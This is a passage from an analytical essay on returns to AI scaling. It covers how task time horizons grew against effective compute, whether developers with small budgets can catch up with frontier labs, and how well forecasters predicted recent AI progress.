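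The time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, grew 1,500-fold in the six years from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it were inversely proportional to the reducible loss, that growth would have required about 10^19 (1,500^6) times as much effective compute. At Ord's rate of 12-fold a year, effective compute grew only about 3 million-fold. The time horizon therefore grew roughly as the square root of effective compute, far faster than the loss alone would suggest. Part of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, tools and training data aimed at useful tasks, which the pretraining loss doesn't capture.

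Algorithmic progress matters more than a one-time constant factor would, because it triples effective compute every year. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the exponent is 1/6, the reducible loss halves about every 20 months. The exponent is not completely fixed either, since the growing transformers of Chen and colleagues gained a larger advantage at higher compute.

*Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short reply to arguments like Ord's, holds that "diminishing returns" should mean returns worse than the known power laws predict. Under that definition, a slow fall in loss is no evidence that scaling has stopped working. But the reply doesn't answer Ord's point that progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures.

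Ord accepts that practical effects may scale much better than technical measures. If doubling the resources spent more than doubles revenue, companies could rationally keep buying small improvements at great expense. Hao and Merrill's theory has a less favourable default assumption, that the price customers will pay grows only as the logarithm of quality.

### Will small budgets catch up?

Researchers at MIT FutureTech draw a different conclusion from diminishing returns. They simulated one developer whose computing budget grows 3.6-fold a year and another who always spends $1,000. Murray reports in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* that the gap between the two developers' models peaks after about five years and then narrows.

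The mechanism is easy to reproduce. Suppose both developers start with the same budget, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power 1/6, and cheaper chips and better algorithms make each dollar go four times further every year. After t years, the gap in loss, as a share of the initial reducible loss, is

4^(−t/6) − 14.4^(−t/6)

where 14.4 is 4 × 3.6. The gap starts at zero, peaks at 24% after about three years, and falls to 9% after ten. The rich developer's model approaches the floor first, and the poor developer's slowly follows.

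But the ratio between the two models' reducible losses keeps growing, and after ten years the poor developer's model has about 8.5 times as much reducible loss as the other. Developers with small budgets catch up if ability depends on the difference in loss, but fall further behind every year if it depends on the ratio, as it would if the length of task a model can complete were inversely proportional to its error rate.

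Once a cheap model and an expensive one can both do an easy task almost perfectly, the remaining difference has little value, and users may choose the cheaper model. Developers with small budgets can therefore catch up on any given task, while the hardest tasks remain out of reach. Jayson Lynch, one of the researchers, also notes that companies with their own high-quality data will be better placed than those that only build larger models.

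### Did forecasters expect too little?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. In March 2025, Todd had published figures that extended existing trends to the end of 2026. Those figures were also too low, though many readers accused the article of repeating company hype.

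These errors are consistent with forecasters having assumed returns that were too low, but they don't prove it. Forecasters can also misjudge how much companies will spend, how quickly algorithms will improve or how soon a laboratory will train for a particular test. The largest error in Cotra's forecast was in algorithmic progress. Superforecasters may have made similar errors. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that their forecasts differed substantially from Cotra's on hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. To isolate the effect of assumed returns, one would have to rerun each forecast with the compute and algorithms that developers actually used and see how much of the error remained.

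Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60% against a result of 72.6%, and the median for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. The large misses were all underestimates. Forecasters who get the pace roughly right for one year can still be far off over several years if growth speeds up, as it did for task lengths.

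The record also comes from unusual domains. Maths and programming have plenty of written examples, and a program can often check an answer in seconds, so developers can use extra compute to generate new training data. By contrast, Subramanian and colleagues' larger weather models fell short of the trend once training repeated the limited data many times. Without transfer from other domains or better use of each example, returns to compute eventually run out in a field with limited data.

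Slow feedback is a separate obstacle. A developer can run thousands of coding attempts in an afternoon, but a faster network doesn't shorten a year-long medical trial. In the long-horizon estimate, Cotra assumed that training would use simulated environments that run much faster than real time, because it would otherwise take too long. Where no good simulator exists, we can't tell from Todd's scores how far skills learned from quick feedback will carry over.

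METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other domains, though the time horizons themselves differ widely. If a domain's time horizon is a hundredth of software's and doubles every seven months, it will reach software's present level in just under four years. A forecast for a field with scarce data or slow feedback would have to use a doubling time measured in that field.
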